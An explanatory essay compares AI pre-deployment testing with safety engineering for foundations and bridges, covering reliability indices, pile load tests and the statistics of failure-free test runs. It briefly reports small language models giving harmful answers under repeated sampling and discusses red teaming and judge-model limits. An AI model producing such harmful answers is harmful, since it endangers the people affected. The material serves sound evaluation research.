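# Comparing AI Safety Testing with Safety Engineering in Construction and Critical Infrastructure

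## The comparison and who makes it

People who argue about regulating artificial intelligence (AI) often compare the pre-deployment testing of AI models with the checks that a foundation, bridge, building or nuclear plant must pass before anyone uses it. Pre-deployment testing means examining a model for dangerous abilities or behaviour before its developer releases it or puts it to use. The comparison mostly concerns frontier models, the general-purpose models at or near the top in ability for their time. A few companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, build these models.

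Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, and co-author of the field's standard textbook, has made this comparison for years. According to Stellar Moments' *Stuart Russell on Why AI Safety Needs a Voice Beyond Big Tech* (2026), he argued in a January 2026 webinar that buildings cannot open until they pass inspection, and that AI developers should likewise prove safety before deployment instead of paying penalties after harm. This is a secondhand summary, so the wording about buildings may not be his. He made the same argument in an earlier talk, transcribed in *AI* (Russell, 2024), where he asked for "an upfront proof as we do for medicines, and airplanes, and nuclear power plants", a list that does not include buildings.

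He wanted developers to show that a system will not cross certain red lines, such as copying itself without permission, breaking into other computers or advising terrorists on biological weapons. He did not ask for proof that a system is safe in general, because he thinks "safe" depends too much on context and culture to define. By September 2026, in NDTV's *On Risk From Superintelligence, Top AI Expert's Chimpanzee-Nukes Analogy*, he was calling for "a barrier across the track" that a system passes only once its developer has demonstrated the necessary safety properties.

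### How testers examine a model

An evaluation is a set of tasks or questions that measures what a model can do or how it behaves. *What Is AI Safety?* (Harding and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) distinguishes capability evaluation, which measures roughly the best performance a model can reach, from safety evaluation, which measures the extent to which it can produce harmful output, such as instructions for making dangerous chemicals. Some evaluations are standard benchmarks for comparing models, and testers build others for a single purpose. In red teaming, people or programs deliberately try to make the system fail or misbehave. They work from a threat model, a description of an attacker's goals, abilities and knowledge, chosen to resemble the malicious users the model will meet after release.

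Developers do much of this testing themselves, with some outside help. Digital Watch's *AI Safety at the Global Level* summarises a 2026 summit session at which Adam Beaumont of the UK's AI Security Institute described the institute's tests before and after deployment, its red-team exercises and Inspect, its open-source evaluation framework. He hoped Inspect would encourage a wider body of independent auditors. Marcus's *Demis Hassabis endorses preflight safety testing for AI* reports with approval that Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, wants frontier developers to start by voluntarily sharing models with a standards body up to 30 days before release. Marcus added that the White House already had some such testing in place, but that it lacked the independence and compulsion he thinks it needs.

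Programmers write conventional software as explicit instructions, usually against a specification, so a tester knows what output to expect and can often trace a failure to a particular line of code. AI used to resemble this. In *Written Testimony* to the US Senate, Russell (2023) recalled that for most of the field's history, researchers broke intelligence into parts, built each part in mathematical terms and could usually predict whether a design change would help, much as in aeronautics or nuclear engineering. Deep learning replaced that approach with training, which makes quintillions or more of small adjustments to billions of numerical parameters, each improving performance on a vast data set. Developers can inspect every parameter and still not understand how the whole system works. When a model fails a test, they have no faulty line to correct, so they train it further. This makes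 bad answers rarer, but Russell noted that one common method does not eliminate them.

He also gave the senators an example of how badly a good record can mislead. Go programs rated more than 1,000 points above the best human player lost to an average player who used an unusual but legal style. Anyone who had tested the programs only against strong conventional opponents would have had no reason to expect those losses.

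### Four claims

The comparison serves at least four claims, and people slide between them:

- The maker bears the burden of proof, and must show that a product is safe enough before other people have to live with the risk.
- Engineering methods transfer to AI, so that hazard analysis, safety margins and load tests, or close equivalents, would work on models.
- AI needs inspectors and codes, meaning independent people who check the work against written standards.
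- Rules should come before a disaster.

Russell's building example is about the burden of proof, as is the position of Max Tegmark, the physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute. In a hearing published on openparliament.ca, he told a Canadian parliamentary committee that AI should be treated like any other industry, with makers showing independent, government-appointed experts that the benefits outweigh the harms.

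This claim can stand even if no engineering method transfers. In a February 2026 interview with Sinha, *‘AI was trained to imitate humans. It has learnt the survival instinct’*, Russell said that red lines are feasible in principle but very difficult in practice, because nobody understands how the systems work. Russell accepts the consequence that developers may not release their systems, since they must prove something they cannot at present prove. In his 2024 talk he told a fable about an aviation industry that breeds ever larger birds to carry passengers, and a regulator that refuses to certify them because the birds eat the passengers or drop them in the ocean. The industry chose its technology, so in his view the missing proof is the industry's problem. A critic could fairly object that a burden of proof nobody can meet amounts to a moratorium. This would hardly trouble Russell, who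 told Sinha that a moratorium "could be a very short" one if somebody produced safe AI tomorrow.

The claim about methods has its own supporters among safety engineers. Chambers (2024), in *Stuart Russell on AI Safety ... "I don't know"*, complained to a system-safety mailing list that AI companies were ignoring 50 years of process development for safety-critical systems. A company could adopt those processes without any law obliging it to prove anything, so the methods can transfer without shifting the burden of proof. Russell's support for this claim is doubtful, although he is the best-known advocate of inspection before opening, because he does not believe that inspecting today's kind of model would be enough. He wants systems that are safe by construction, so that "we don't have to do any testing", and hopes to build them from parts that engineers understand and can analyse as they analyse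 a nuclear plant.

Inspectors can exist even where no law requires proof of safety in advance. In KPBS's *What can nuclear power's past tell us about AI safety?*, David Victor, who studies public policy at the University of California, San Diego, said that after the Three Mile Island accident of 1979, nuclear companies saw that the worst performer among them could ruin the rest. They set up peer inspections of every commercial reactor in North America, which were informal and non-binding at first. Russell's favourite precedent is similar. According to Stellar Moments, he recounted how insurers founded Underwriters Laboratories, a certification body, after early domestic electricity had caused frequent fires and electrocutions.

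Both stories support having inspectors, but they don't support putting rules in place first, since in each case the inspectors arrived after the accidents. The argument for early rules therefore needs a premise that the history of engineering does not provide, that the first AI disaster might be too large to learn from. *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts*, an October 2026 opinion piece in Common Dreams, relies on that premise. It argues that insurance, bonds and compensation funds all depend on somebody being able to pay for the harm afterwards, and nobody can pay for an existential one. Russell had made the point more plainly in Fortune (2023): "We can't afford to take 30 or 40 years".

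Governments may not move early. In *Waiting for the AI Chernobyl*, Russell tells Gilman that the head of one AI company, whom he would not name, expects no government action until a disaster on the scale of Chernobyl, and considers that the best case. This is hearsay about one executive's forecast, and Gilman also reports a partial counterexample in which the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend its model Fable 5 three days after release because testing had revealed cyberattack capabilities. The department lifted the restrictions a couple of weeks later. Officials acted on test results without waiting for a catastrophe, though they did wait for the release. Early rules also need not require prior approval. A liability statute passed this year would meet the demand for early action without changing the burden of proof.

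### How to judge an argument from analogy

Someone who argues from analogy infers that, because two things are alike in some respects, a further property of one also belongs to the other. The number of similarities does not settle whether the argument is good. In *Models and Analogies in Science* (1966), the philosopher of science Mary Hesse sorted the features of the two things into a positive analogy (those known to be shared), a negative analogy (those known to differ) and a neutral analogy (those not yet known to be either). She also required that the shared features have the right causal relation to the further property. For AI and buildings, this means checking whether the shared features are the reason the conclusion holds for buildings, and whether any difference breaks the link between those features and the conclusion.

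The case for putting the burden of proof on the builder does not depend on steel or concrete. Authorities inspect a building before it opens for roughly these reasons: occupants cannot judge the structure for themselves, a collapse kills people who had no say in the design, and the builder controls the work and knows most about it. Neural networks do differ from buildings, because they are software and nobody can see how they work, but these differences don't weaken the argument. If anything, opacity strengthens it, because users are even less able to check for themselves.

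The similarity that does matter is the severity of the harm, and a sceptic should challenge it. In Mint's *AI pioneer Stuart Russell warns of catastrophic risks at New Delhi summit* (2026), Sarah Erfani of the University of Melbourne called the risks serious but did not expect "doom and gloom in the next five years". Russell, who judges AI by the numerical risk limits for nuclear plants, agrees that the standard of proof should vary with the harm. He would tolerate an occasional impersonation of a human far more readily than a small chance of extinction. If the danger is less severe, a developer needs to provide less proof of safety, but must still provide some unless the harms are trivial.

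The same opacity makes it much harder to transfer methods from engineering to AI. A load test on a pile is informative because engineers understand how soil and concrete respond to load, and can say roughly what load to expect. At a meeting documented in ITU's *AI Governance Day*, Russell pointed to the black-box character of deep learning as an obstacle to applying comparable safety standards to AI. He has also noted that malicious users look for a model's weak points, whereas earthquakes do not target a building's. Opacity may not prevent the transfer, since medicines pass clinical trials even when their mechanism is obscure, but it means that evidence about models has to come mostly from observed behaviour, with less theory to support generalising beyond the cases observed.

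Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares describe a more radical difference in *A Closer Look at Before and After*, part of the online companion to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that developers would have to align a superintelligence, that is, give it aims compatible with human ones, before it was capable of killing them, and that the alignment would then have to hold afterwards, in conditions that no one could have thoroughly tested. An engineer can put the full working load on a bridge with no one on it, but if they are right, developers could not run an equivalent test on a superintelligence. Their argument bears much less on a test of whether a current model will help somebody make a pathogen, because testers can reproduce a good part of the conditions of use.

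### The building metaphor inside the field

AI researchers adopted the language of construction before most regulators did. In 2021 Rishi Bommasani and colleagues at Stanford University, in *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models*, introduced the name "foundation model" for a model that developers train on broad data and then adapt to many different tasks. They rejected "general-purpose model" because it doesn't convey that the model is unfinished and that other people build on it. They also wanted the name to suggest stability and safety. They warned that badly constructed foundations are a recipe for disaster, and that a defect in the model passes to everything developers derive from it. Although they chose a name that reflects how much depends on these models, they conceded that nobody could yet say whether the models were trustworthy.

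Three years later, the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (Bengio, 2024), an interim survey with 75 contributing experts, named the construction of bridges and skyscrapers among the precedents for safety engineering, which it treated as one approach to managing AI risk. This endorses the discipline more than it shows that its methods work on models. According to the survey's summary, the available technical methods for assessing and reducing risk "all have limitations", and current techniques for explaining a model's outputs are severely limited.

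Some researchers go further and treat AI safety as a branch of safety engineering. Harding and Kirk-Giannini call this the Engineering Conception. They argue that it has no content unless it means that safety engineering has distinctive methods and that work counts as AI safety to the extent that it applies those methods to AI. Such methods include identifying hazards, analysing how likely each one is and managing the total risk. Much technical research fits this definition, including work on detecting anomalous inputs and on distribution shift (a difference between the conditions in which a system is tested and those in which it is used).

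They object that the definition leaves out part of the field, and they prefer to count any research that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI. The definition excludes theoretical arguments about what goals an advanced system might acquire, philosophical work on what a system's aims should be, and governance proposals such as licensing models by the computing power used to train them, because none of these use engineering methods. The objection works against the strong version, on which engineering defines the field, and they grant that many authors say only that AI developers should learn from safety engineers. It also depends on a fairly narrow idea of engineering method, since permits and codes are part of how engineers keep buildings standing. On that narrow reading, the Engineering Conception would exclude a proposal to license AI models before release from AI safety, even though such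 a license is about as close as AI policy comes to a building permit.

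## How engineers show that a foundation or structure is safe

To show that a building will stand, engineers usually combine ground investigation, calculation, checks on materials and supervision of the work, and sometimes add a load test. *The second generation Eurocodes* (2025), a slide set from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, lists four accepted ways to verify a foundation: calculation, prescriptive rules, testing and the observational method, in which engineers adjust the design as they watch how the ground behaves.

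The Eurocodes are Europe's common codes for structural design. Eurocode 0 (EN 1990) contains the general principles, and Eurocode 7 (EN 1997) covers foundations and other work in the ground. A second generation is replacing the first, which the British standards body, BSI, will withdraw in March 2028. The numbers below come from the first generation unless otherwise noted.

### From boreholes to opening day

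Suppose a developer wants to build an office block on piles, the long columns of concrete or steel that carry a building's weight down to firmer ground. Engineers begin by drilling boreholes, testing soil samples in a laboratory and measuring the ground's resistance in place. Even a thorough investigation samples only a tiny part of the ground, and soil may behave differently under the building than in the test. The European Committee for Standardization's *EN 1997-1* (2004), the main part of Eurocode 7, lists several reasons for this difference: fissures can matter more in the ground than in a small sample, water seeping through the soil softens it, and construction work disturbs it.

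Engineers design with a characteristic value of the soil's strength rather than the most likely value. Eurocode 7 defines the characteristic value as a cautious estimate of the value that governs the failure in question. If engineers use statistics to choose it, the calculated probability that a worse value governs should be no more than 5%. A foundation usually bears on far more ground than any sample contains, so the governing value is often an average over a large zone. Where a single weak spot could cause the failure, engineers have to estimate the lowest value instead.

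Engineers also need to know the loads, which include the building's own weight, its occupants, wind and snow. The ground adds others, such as water pressure and settling soil that drags a pile downwards. In the United States, engineers take design loads from ASCE 7, a standard from the American Society of Civil Engineers that also covers floods, tsunamis, earthquakes and fire.

In the main calculation, the engineer increases the loads and reduces the strengths by partial factors, which are safety margins for separate sources of uncertainty. The engineer then checks that the design effect of the loads does not exceed the design resistance. This check is repeated for each limit state, which is a way the structure could fail or become unusable, such as the soil giving way, the concrete breaking, groundwater lifting the building, or the building settling so far that its walls crack.

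The partial factors come mostly from experience rather than statistics. According to CEN's *Eurocode* (2002), the text of Eurocode 0, the main principle behind most of them was calibration to long experience of building. Committees chose factors that gave designs much like those that had already served well, and used probability theory to refine the factors. An engineer who follows the code therefore relies on the record of many earlier buildings.

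During construction, other people check that the building matches the design. Steel arrives with certificates of its tested properties, and technicians crush sample cubes of concrete to confirm its strength. Eurocode 0 recommends more checking where failure would have worse consequences. Designers may check their own calculations for a barn, but an outside organisation should check those for a large concert hall, and a similar scale applies to inspection on site. JRC explains that under the second generation of Eurocode 7, designers must now also produce plans for how builders will carry out the design. Occupants move in only after these steps, and usually after a building inspector has accepted the work.

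### The factor of safety and the reliability index

The oldest measure of safety margin is the factor of safety, the ratio between the load a structure can bear and the load its engineers expect it to bear. Raison's *Pile Design to BS EN 1997-1:2004 (EC7) and the National Annex* (2013) gives the traditional British values for piles as 2.0 to 3.0 in compression and at least 3.0 in tension. Engineers chose a value within that range based on the quality of the ground investigation, what they already knew about the site and whether load tests were planned. The factor partly covered uncertainty, so engineers could use a lower value when they had better information.

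A factor of safety doesn't show how likely failure is, because it leaves out how much strength and load vary. Engineers use the reliability index for that. Let R be the strength of a pile and S the largest load it will meet during the building's life. If R and S are independent and each follows a normal distribution, the bell curve of statistics, the index β is:

β = (mean of R − mean of S) / √(variance of R + variance of S)

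Variance is the square of the standard deviation, so the denominator of β is the standard deviation of R − S. The pile fails when R − S is zero or less, and β is the number of standard deviations between the average value of R − S and zero.

If a pile's strength has a mean of 200 and a standard deviation of 20, in any unit of force, and its load has a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 20, the factor of safety is 2. The reliability index is 100 / √(400 + 400), or 3.54, and the probability of failure is about 1 in 5,000. If the ground is less uniform and the standard deviation of the strength is 40, the factor of safety is still 2, but the reliability index drops to 2.24 and the probability of failure rises to about 1 in 80.

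Eurocode 0 recommends minimum values of the index for ultimate limit states, which involve collapse or similar failure. The last column of this table gives the failure probability that each fifty-year index implies.

| Example | Index over 1 year | Index over 50 years | Implied failure probability over 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grandstand or large concert hall | 5.2 | 4.3 | about 1 in 120,000 |
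| Homes and offices | 4.7 | 3.8 | about 1 in 14,000 |
| Farm building or greenhouse | 4.2 | 3.3 | about 1 in 2,100 |

The pile in the example, at 3.54, would do for a greenhouse but not for the office block.

American targets look looser. STRUCTURE magazine's *What Has Changed and Why?* reports that the 2022 edition of ASCE 7 has an index of 3.0 for ordinary buildings where failure is ductile, meaning that the structure bends and gives warning before it breaks. This corresponds to an annual failure probability of 3 in 100,000. Over fifty years, the probability of failure is roughly 20 times the European figure for offices. The American targets are stricter where failure would be sudden and would spread. The American Institute of Steel Construction (AISC, 2010) reproduced a table from an earlier edition that has indices from 3.5 to 4.5 for such cases, depending on the importance of the building.

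Earthquakes have separate targets. In a second table that AISC reproduced, the limit on the probability of total or partial collapse in the maximum earthquake that the code considers is 10% for ordinary buildings and 3% for the most essential ones. These probabilities apply only if that very rare earthquake happens, so they must be multiplied by the chance of such an earthquake before they can be compared with the annual ones. They show that the engineers who wrote the code did not promise that buildings would survive every event they could foresee.

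Caltrans, California's transport department, calibrated the factors for bridge foundation piles to reliability indices of 2.33 and 3.0. An index of 2.33 means a single pile has a failure probability of about 1 in 100, but piles usually stand in groups, and the others can take up the load of a weak one. *Target Reliability*, guidance from the Joint Committee on Structural Safety (JCSS), recommends that targets usually be lower for existing structures than for new ones, because strengthening a finished structure costs much more than adding material at the design stage.

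CEN calls these probabilities notional values for calibrating codes and comparing structures, which do not necessarily match real failure rates. The actual rate depends heavily on human error, which the calculation leaves out. The codes also meet their targets only approximately. When JRC calculated the reliability index for typical structural members, using individual European countries' chosen settings, the results ranged from 2.9 for a composite floor slab in Latvia to 6.8 for a masonry wall in the United Kingdom. JRC considered this a good result overall, since a whole structure is normally more reliable than one of its members, but the failure probabilities at the two ends of the range differ by a factor of several hundred million.

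Practising engineers may not know how likely their foundations are to fail. In a US survey of foundation practice by the National Academies, 67% of respondents said the failure probability of their pile groups was unknown, although 77% carried out static load tests on driven piles. They followed the codes and tested piles, neither of which required them to know this probability.

### Loading a pile to prove it

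In a proof load test, engineers load a finished structure or pile to a set level to show that it can bear at least that much. Structville's *Design of Pile Foundation Using Pile Load Test (Eurocode 7)* (2018), an engineering guide, describes the usual arrangement for a pile. A hydraulic jack on the pile's head pushes up against a large dead weight, or against a beam anchored to neighbouring piles, forcing the test pile into the ground. In a maintained load test, the crew raises the load in steps, holds each one and records the settlement. In a constant rate of penetration test, they push the pile down at a steady speed and record the force needed.

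Engineers may measure a pile's actual strength by loading a preliminary test pile until it fails. This pile will not carry the building. They load a working pile only to a proof load, often 1.5 times its working load, because it must then support the building. Many piles don't break but sink further with each increase in load, so engineers have to define failure by convention. Where the plot of settlement against load has no clear break, Eurocode 7 defines failure as settlement equal to 10% of the diameter of the pile's base, which is 60 mm for a pile 600 mm across.

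Owners and insurers set much tighter limits for everyday use. The *Piling Good Practice Guide* (2019) from LABC Warranty, a British provider of building warranties, allows up to 10 mm of long-term settlement at the working load and 15 mm at 1.5 times the working load, unless the project's engineer sets stricter limits. A load test lasts hours or days, but clay can keep compressing for years, so engineers have to calculate the long-term settlement from the test readings before they can compare it with a long-term limit.

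Load tests are expensive, and engineers test only a small share of the piles. UK design rules allow lower partial factors for driven piles if engineers verify the settlement by load test or by an equally reliable calculation. The factors then fall from 1.7 to 1.5 at the pile's base and from 1.5 to 1.3 along its shaft (Raison Foster Associates, 2012), so a designer can count on 13% to 15% more resistance from the same pile. To use the lower factors on the basis of load tests, engineers must test more than 1% of the piles to at least 1.5 times the design's representative load, under the UK's national annex to Eurocode 7.

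Some designers prefer to pay for extra concrete rather than load-test the piles. The *Bearing Pile Design Report for 5-17 Haverstock Hill, Camden*, for a development in London, uses higher factors of safety so that no pile load tests are needed. The code allows this. A building can therefore open without any load tests on its foundations, so it is wrong to cite construction as an industry that load-tests everything before use.

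Bridge engineers use the same principle with loaded lorries. They park the lorries where the weight will bend the structure most, adding them in stages, and measure how far the deck sags and how much the steel or concrete stretches. The engineers stop the test if the readings depart from the calculation or keep growing under a constant load. After unloading, they check that the deck has sprung back, because a permanent sag would suggest damage.

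### Why engineers learn so much from one test

Before any test, the pile with a mean strength of 200 might have a strength of 210 or, with bad luck, 140. If it survives a proof load of 170 without damage, and nothing else about the pile or the load has changed, the engineer can rule out every strength below 170 and must spread all the probability over the strengths above it. The probability of failure then falls from about 1 in 4,900 to about 1 in 90,000, equivalent to an index of about 4.2. The pile fell short of the European target for offices before the test and now exceeds it comfortably. The estimate has changed because the engineer has learned that the pile is not one of the weak ones, although the pile is no stronger than it was. JRC's *Reliability background of the Eurocodes* (2024) treats proof loads on existing structures in this way, as observations that engineers use to update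 an estimate of reliability.

The gain rises steeply with the test load. If the same pile had survived a load of only 120, a fifth more than the average load in service, the probability of failure would have fallen from 1 in 4,900 to about 1 in 5,100. Surviving a load of 150 would have lowered it to about 1 in 12,000. Nearly every pile of this type would pass at 120, so engineers learn almost nothing from a pass at that load. At 170, about 1 pile in 15 would fail, and the project would have to replace each failed pile or add others beside it.

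The arithmetic works because loads of the same kind can be ranked by size. A pile that bears 170 units of steady downward force will also bear 100 or 130, so engineers need not test the smaller loads. (Software inputs cannot be ranked this way.) But a test with one kind of load does not show that the pile will bear another kind. A pile that has passed in compression may still pull out of the ground under uplift, and one that bears a steady weight may loosen when waves push it sideways a million times.

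A proof load also gives only a lower limit on strength. The National Academies describe this problem at the Hastings Bridge over the Mississippi in Minnesota, where crews drove piles until they would go no further into the rock. In a dynamic test, engineers strike the pile with a hammer and calculate its resistance from the force and motion at its head. If the pile sits on rock and hardly moves, the blow has not tested its full resistance, and the engineers can't tell how much more it has. This is often enough to show safety, provided the demonstrated limit is above the required load.

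A load test rules out low strengths only for the piles that survived it. Engineers get evidence about the untested piles by comparing the test results with their predictions. Eurocode 0 recommends that engineers write a test plan beforehand with the expected results, the likely modes of failure and the calculation behind them, and run pilot tests if they seriously doubt which mode will be critical. If they calculated a settlement of 6 mm and measure 6 mm, they have some support for their assumptions about the soil, which they also used to design the other piles. A settlement of 14 mm might still pass the acceptance limit, but it would mean that they had misunderstood something about the site, and a competent engineer would want to know what before trusting the other piles.

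A good match at one spot is weak support if the ground varies, but engineers can also draw on a larger set of comparisons. *Interpretation, Appraisal, and Applications*, a chapter of a US study from the National Academies, compares calculated pile capacities with those measured in load tests, sorted by soil, pile type and calculation method, and derives resistance factors from the errors. An engineer who uses one of these methods therefore has some idea of how wrong its predictions tend to be.

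### Building before the ground is fully known

Sometimes engineers cannot learn enough about the ground before they start. Ralph Peck, an American specialist in soil mechanics, described how to handle this in his lecture *Advantages and Limitations of the Observational Method in Applied Soil Mechanics* (1969). According to *What is the observational method?*, from Britain's Institution of Civil Engineers, Peck thought that site investigations took a lot of effort and still gave an incomplete picture.

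In Peck's procedure, engineers investigate until they know the general pattern of the ground, then work out the most probable conditions and the most unfavourable ones they can conceive of. They base the design on the most probable conditions. They choose what to measure during construction, such as the movement of a wall, and calculate the readings they would expect under each set of conditions. Before work starts, they also decide how they will respond to every significant deviation they can foresee. Monitoring without these planned responses does not count as using the method. They then build, measure, and change the design to suit what they find.

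*The Observational Method*, a June 2026 conference paper by O'Brien, Liew and colleagues, compares Peck's steps with the rules in Eurocode 7, the first code to permit the method explicitly. Under the code, engineers must set acceptable limits of behaviour before construction, show an acceptable probability that the structure will stay within them, and prepare a monitoring plan and contingency actions. Many teams use a traffic-light system to classify the monitoring readings. Work continues if readings are green, the team does closer analysis if they are amber, and it carries out the contingency plan if they are red. The red trigger must be far enough below the real limit to leave time to carry out the plan.

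Unlike Peck, O'Brien and colleagues consider it usually inappropriate to start from the most probable conditions. They recommend starting with a more cautious design, which the team relaxes in stages as the measurements come in. The team and an independent checker review the data at agreed points. The team makes a planned change, such as leaving out some temporary props, only if analysis shows that later stages will stay within the limits.

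The method fails where a structure can collapse faster than engineers can respond. At Limehouse Basin in London, engineers had designed a temporary wall for the most probable soil strength. A trial with one prop softened indicated that the wall might fail within seven days, too soon for them to prevent it. At Heathrow's Terminal 5, the tunnel lining could have collapsed suddenly, and engineers could not measure the stress around the ring, which was the only measurement that would have warned them. They removed the danger with local works and still used the method for most of the basement.

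A third case is more troubling because nobody predicted the damage. Tunnelling near three multi-storey car parks at Heathrow caused small ground movements. One car park cracked badly after only 5 to 10 mm of movement, while two apparently similar ones withstood larger movements without significant damage. The damaged car park had stiff columns cast into isolated foundations, which made it unusually sensitive to sideways movement. O'Brien and colleagues reasonably call it a far outlier, but engineers would have been wrong to generalise from the other two.

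### What load tests miss

A load test shows how a structure responds to one kind of load on the day of the test. It can miss fatigue, the slow growth of cracks under repeated loading, which may take decades and millions of passing vehicles. A bridge can easily carry a heavy static load while a crack is still too small to matter. For fatigue, Eurocode 0 ties the fifty-year target reliability index to how easily engineers can inspect and repair the part and how well the structure tolerates a crack, with values from 1.5 to 3.8. The lowest targets make sense only for parts that inspectors can see and keep checking while the structure is in use.

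Engineers also can't test for a load they haven't thought of. A bridge tested with rows of lorries may never have been tested against a drifting ship, and extra strength against downward weight may be of little use against a blow from the side.

Scour, the removal of soil from around a foundation by flowing water, takes away support that was there during a load test. In April 1987 the Schoharie Creek Bridge on the New York State Thruway collapsed during a flood, more than thirty years after it opened, and ten people died. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the water had eroded the soil beneath the footings. It said the probable cause was the Thruway Authority's failure to maintain the riprap, the heavy stones that should have protected the piers. A load test in 1954 would not have revealed the problem, because the soil was still in place.

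## What a passed test says about an AI model

When a foundation pile survives a proof load, engineers know it is at least that strong. A passed test on an AI model supports a weaker claim, about how often the model fails. The strength of that claim depends mostly on how many trials the testers ran and how they chose the prompts they gave the model.

### Ten thousand prompts without a failure

Suppose testers put n prompts to a model and get no harmful answer. If the model fails on a proportion p of all such prompts, and the trials are independent, the chance of n clean results in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. For 95% confidence, testers look for the value of p at which a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

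(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. After 10,000 clean trials, the upper bound on the failure rate is 3 in 10,000. The true rate may be far lower, but the clean run alone doesn't show that. The bound matters because deployed language models receive billions of queries a day, according to *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025).

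| Clean trials | 95% upper bound on failure rate | Failures a day at that rate, with a billion requests |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3 in 1,000 | 3 million |
| 10,000 | 3 in 10,000 | 300,000 |
| 1 million | 3 in 1 million | 3,000 |
| 3 billion | 1 in 1 billion | 1 |

It may be tolerable for a model to give 300,000 rude replies a day, but one reply a day with usable instructions for a weapon is too many. Hardly any test set is large enough to rule out failures that rare.

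Testers can easily overstate n. If they write 100 prompts and make 100 variants of each, they have 10,000 trials, but these may not all be independent. In the worst case, where all the variants of a prompt succeed or fail together, n is 100 and the bound is 3%.

A model can also answer the same prompt differently each time, because it usually picks its words partly at random. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) tested five small open models on 313 harmful requests, using an automated judge to mark the answers. When Llama-3.1-8B gave only its most likely answer, it complied harmfully with 1.6% of the requests. After 10,000 attempts at each request, it had given at least one harmful answer to 74% of them. For Olmo-3-7B, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%. These models are much less capable than frontier models, so the percentages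 may not apply to larger ones, but they show that one refusal is weak evidence that a model will refuse every time, which matters for a prompt that thousands of people may send.

### Why software engineers doubted testing

Software engineers confronted this arithmetic decades ago. In 1985 David Parnas, a computer scientist who had consulted widely on US defence projects, resigned from a panel advising on the Strategic Defense Initiative, a planned shield against nuclear missiles. In *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems*, Parnas (1985) argued that software is less reliable than other engineering products partly because it lacks continuity. In a continuous system, such as a beam within its working range, a small change in the input always causes a correspondingly small change in the output. He wrote that such a system "can contain no hidden surprises". An engineer who has tested a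 beam at two loads within that range can therefore predict how it will behave at the loads between them.

Digital systems have separate states and can jump from one behaviour to another. Early ones had so few states that engineers could test them all. Computer chips have far more, but they consist largely of small repeated circuits that engineers can test exhaustively. Software has neither continuity nor much repetition, and Parnas thought better technology would not remove this difference.

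His argument only partly applies to AI models. A neural network does arithmetic on numbers that can vary smoothly, and it repeats the same kind of layer many times. But each layer has its own learned parameters, so testing one provides little information about the rest. The words users type also cannot vary smoothly, and a model may respond very differently to two sentences with nearly the same meaning.

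Even without continuity, a long enough run of clean trials would show that failures are rare. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), NASA researchers Butler and Finelli calculated how long that run would have to be. Their example was a system with a permitted failure probability of one in a billion over a ten-hour mission, which implies an average of 10 billion hours between failures. Testers running one copy would wait an average of 1.14 million years to see a failure. Running 10,000 copies at once would cut the wait to 114 years, but Butler and Finelli noted that budgets rarely allow more than ten.

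A limit of one failure per billion hours is somewhat easier to meet. By the 3/n rule, it takes 3 billion failure-free hours, or roughly 340,000 years for one copy. Such a limit is reasonable for aircraft. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) noted that it still leaves about a one in ten chance of a failure in each critical system across a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years.

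An observer who knows only that a program has run for 1,000 hours without failing should give it an even chance of surviving the next 1,000. To give it an even chance of surviving a billion hours, the observer needs either a billion hours without failure or a strong reason for confidence before the test began. Engineers who test a foundation pile have such a reason in soil theory and the record of similar piles. AI testers have much less prior knowledge, so they need many more trials to reach the same confidence.

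Finding and fixing faults doesn't solve the problem. Littlewood and Strigini described a command and control system whose programmers repaired each fault as it appeared. Between the 40th and 130th failures, total testing time grew almost twelvefold, while the estimated time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. Testing finds the frequent faults first and leaves the rare ones. In data from some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running.

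A repair can also introduce a new fault, so testers cannot simply count the hours of failure-free testing from before it. AI developers have the same problem when they retrain a model after a failed test, and it is arguably worse for them because retraining can change behaviour unrelated to the failure.

Butler and Finelli allowed an exception for systems that work slowly but can be tested fast. If a system receives one input a day and testers can try ten a second, the testers can reach the aircraft target in 1.3 years. Chat models have a similar advantage. Developers can run thousands of copies at once, and 3 billion test prompts would take roughly as much computing as serving a billion requests a day for three days.

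A long test still needs a reliable way to judge the answers. Looking back after two decades, Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, found that cheaper computing had made much longer tests feasible. The limit was now doubt about the test set-up, including whether it could reliably tell right outputs from wrong ones. With language models, the judge is often another model. If it misses half the failures, the upper bound on the failure rate doubles to 6/n. If it wrongly flags one acceptable answer in 1,000, a test of 3 billion prompts produces 3 million false alarms. Littlewood and Strigini also complained that people cited them for a fixed ceiling on what testing can prove, which they had never proposed. They thought the limit depended on the system and on the evidence available about it.

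### There is no heaviest prompt

Once a pile has carried a heavy load, engineers don't need to test it with lighter ones. Littlewood and Strigini explained in 1993 that software testers can't do the same, because software fails under specific, non-obvious combinations of events, and there is usually no single stress that testers can increase until the program breaks. Stress testing helps programmers find bugs, but they can't use the results to calculate a failure rate for lighter use.

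AI testers call a prompt hard if it has defeated other models or took a specialist hours to devise. A model that resists such a prompt may still answer a plainer request for the same thing, much as the Go programs in Russell's testimony lost to an average player. Angell and colleagues found that rewording a request, with no attempt to trick the model, could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. This suggests that prompts have no equivalent of weight, which should be about the same for two phrasings of one request.

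Testers can rank tests by the number of attempts, because a model that has refused a prompt 10,000 times in a row has also refused it the first 100 times. But these tests cover only repeated use of one wording, and an attacker can change the wording.

Red teaming is still worth doing, since one successful attack disproves a claim that the model never fails and gives the developer something to fix. It is much less informative about how often the model fails. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) point out in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* that automated red teaming shifts towards the prompts that work, so it doesn't measure how often such prompts would otherwise turn up. A search that finds nothing is also hard to interpret. Jones and colleagues note that a search program may look in the wrong place, or may find failures too rare to occur in practice.

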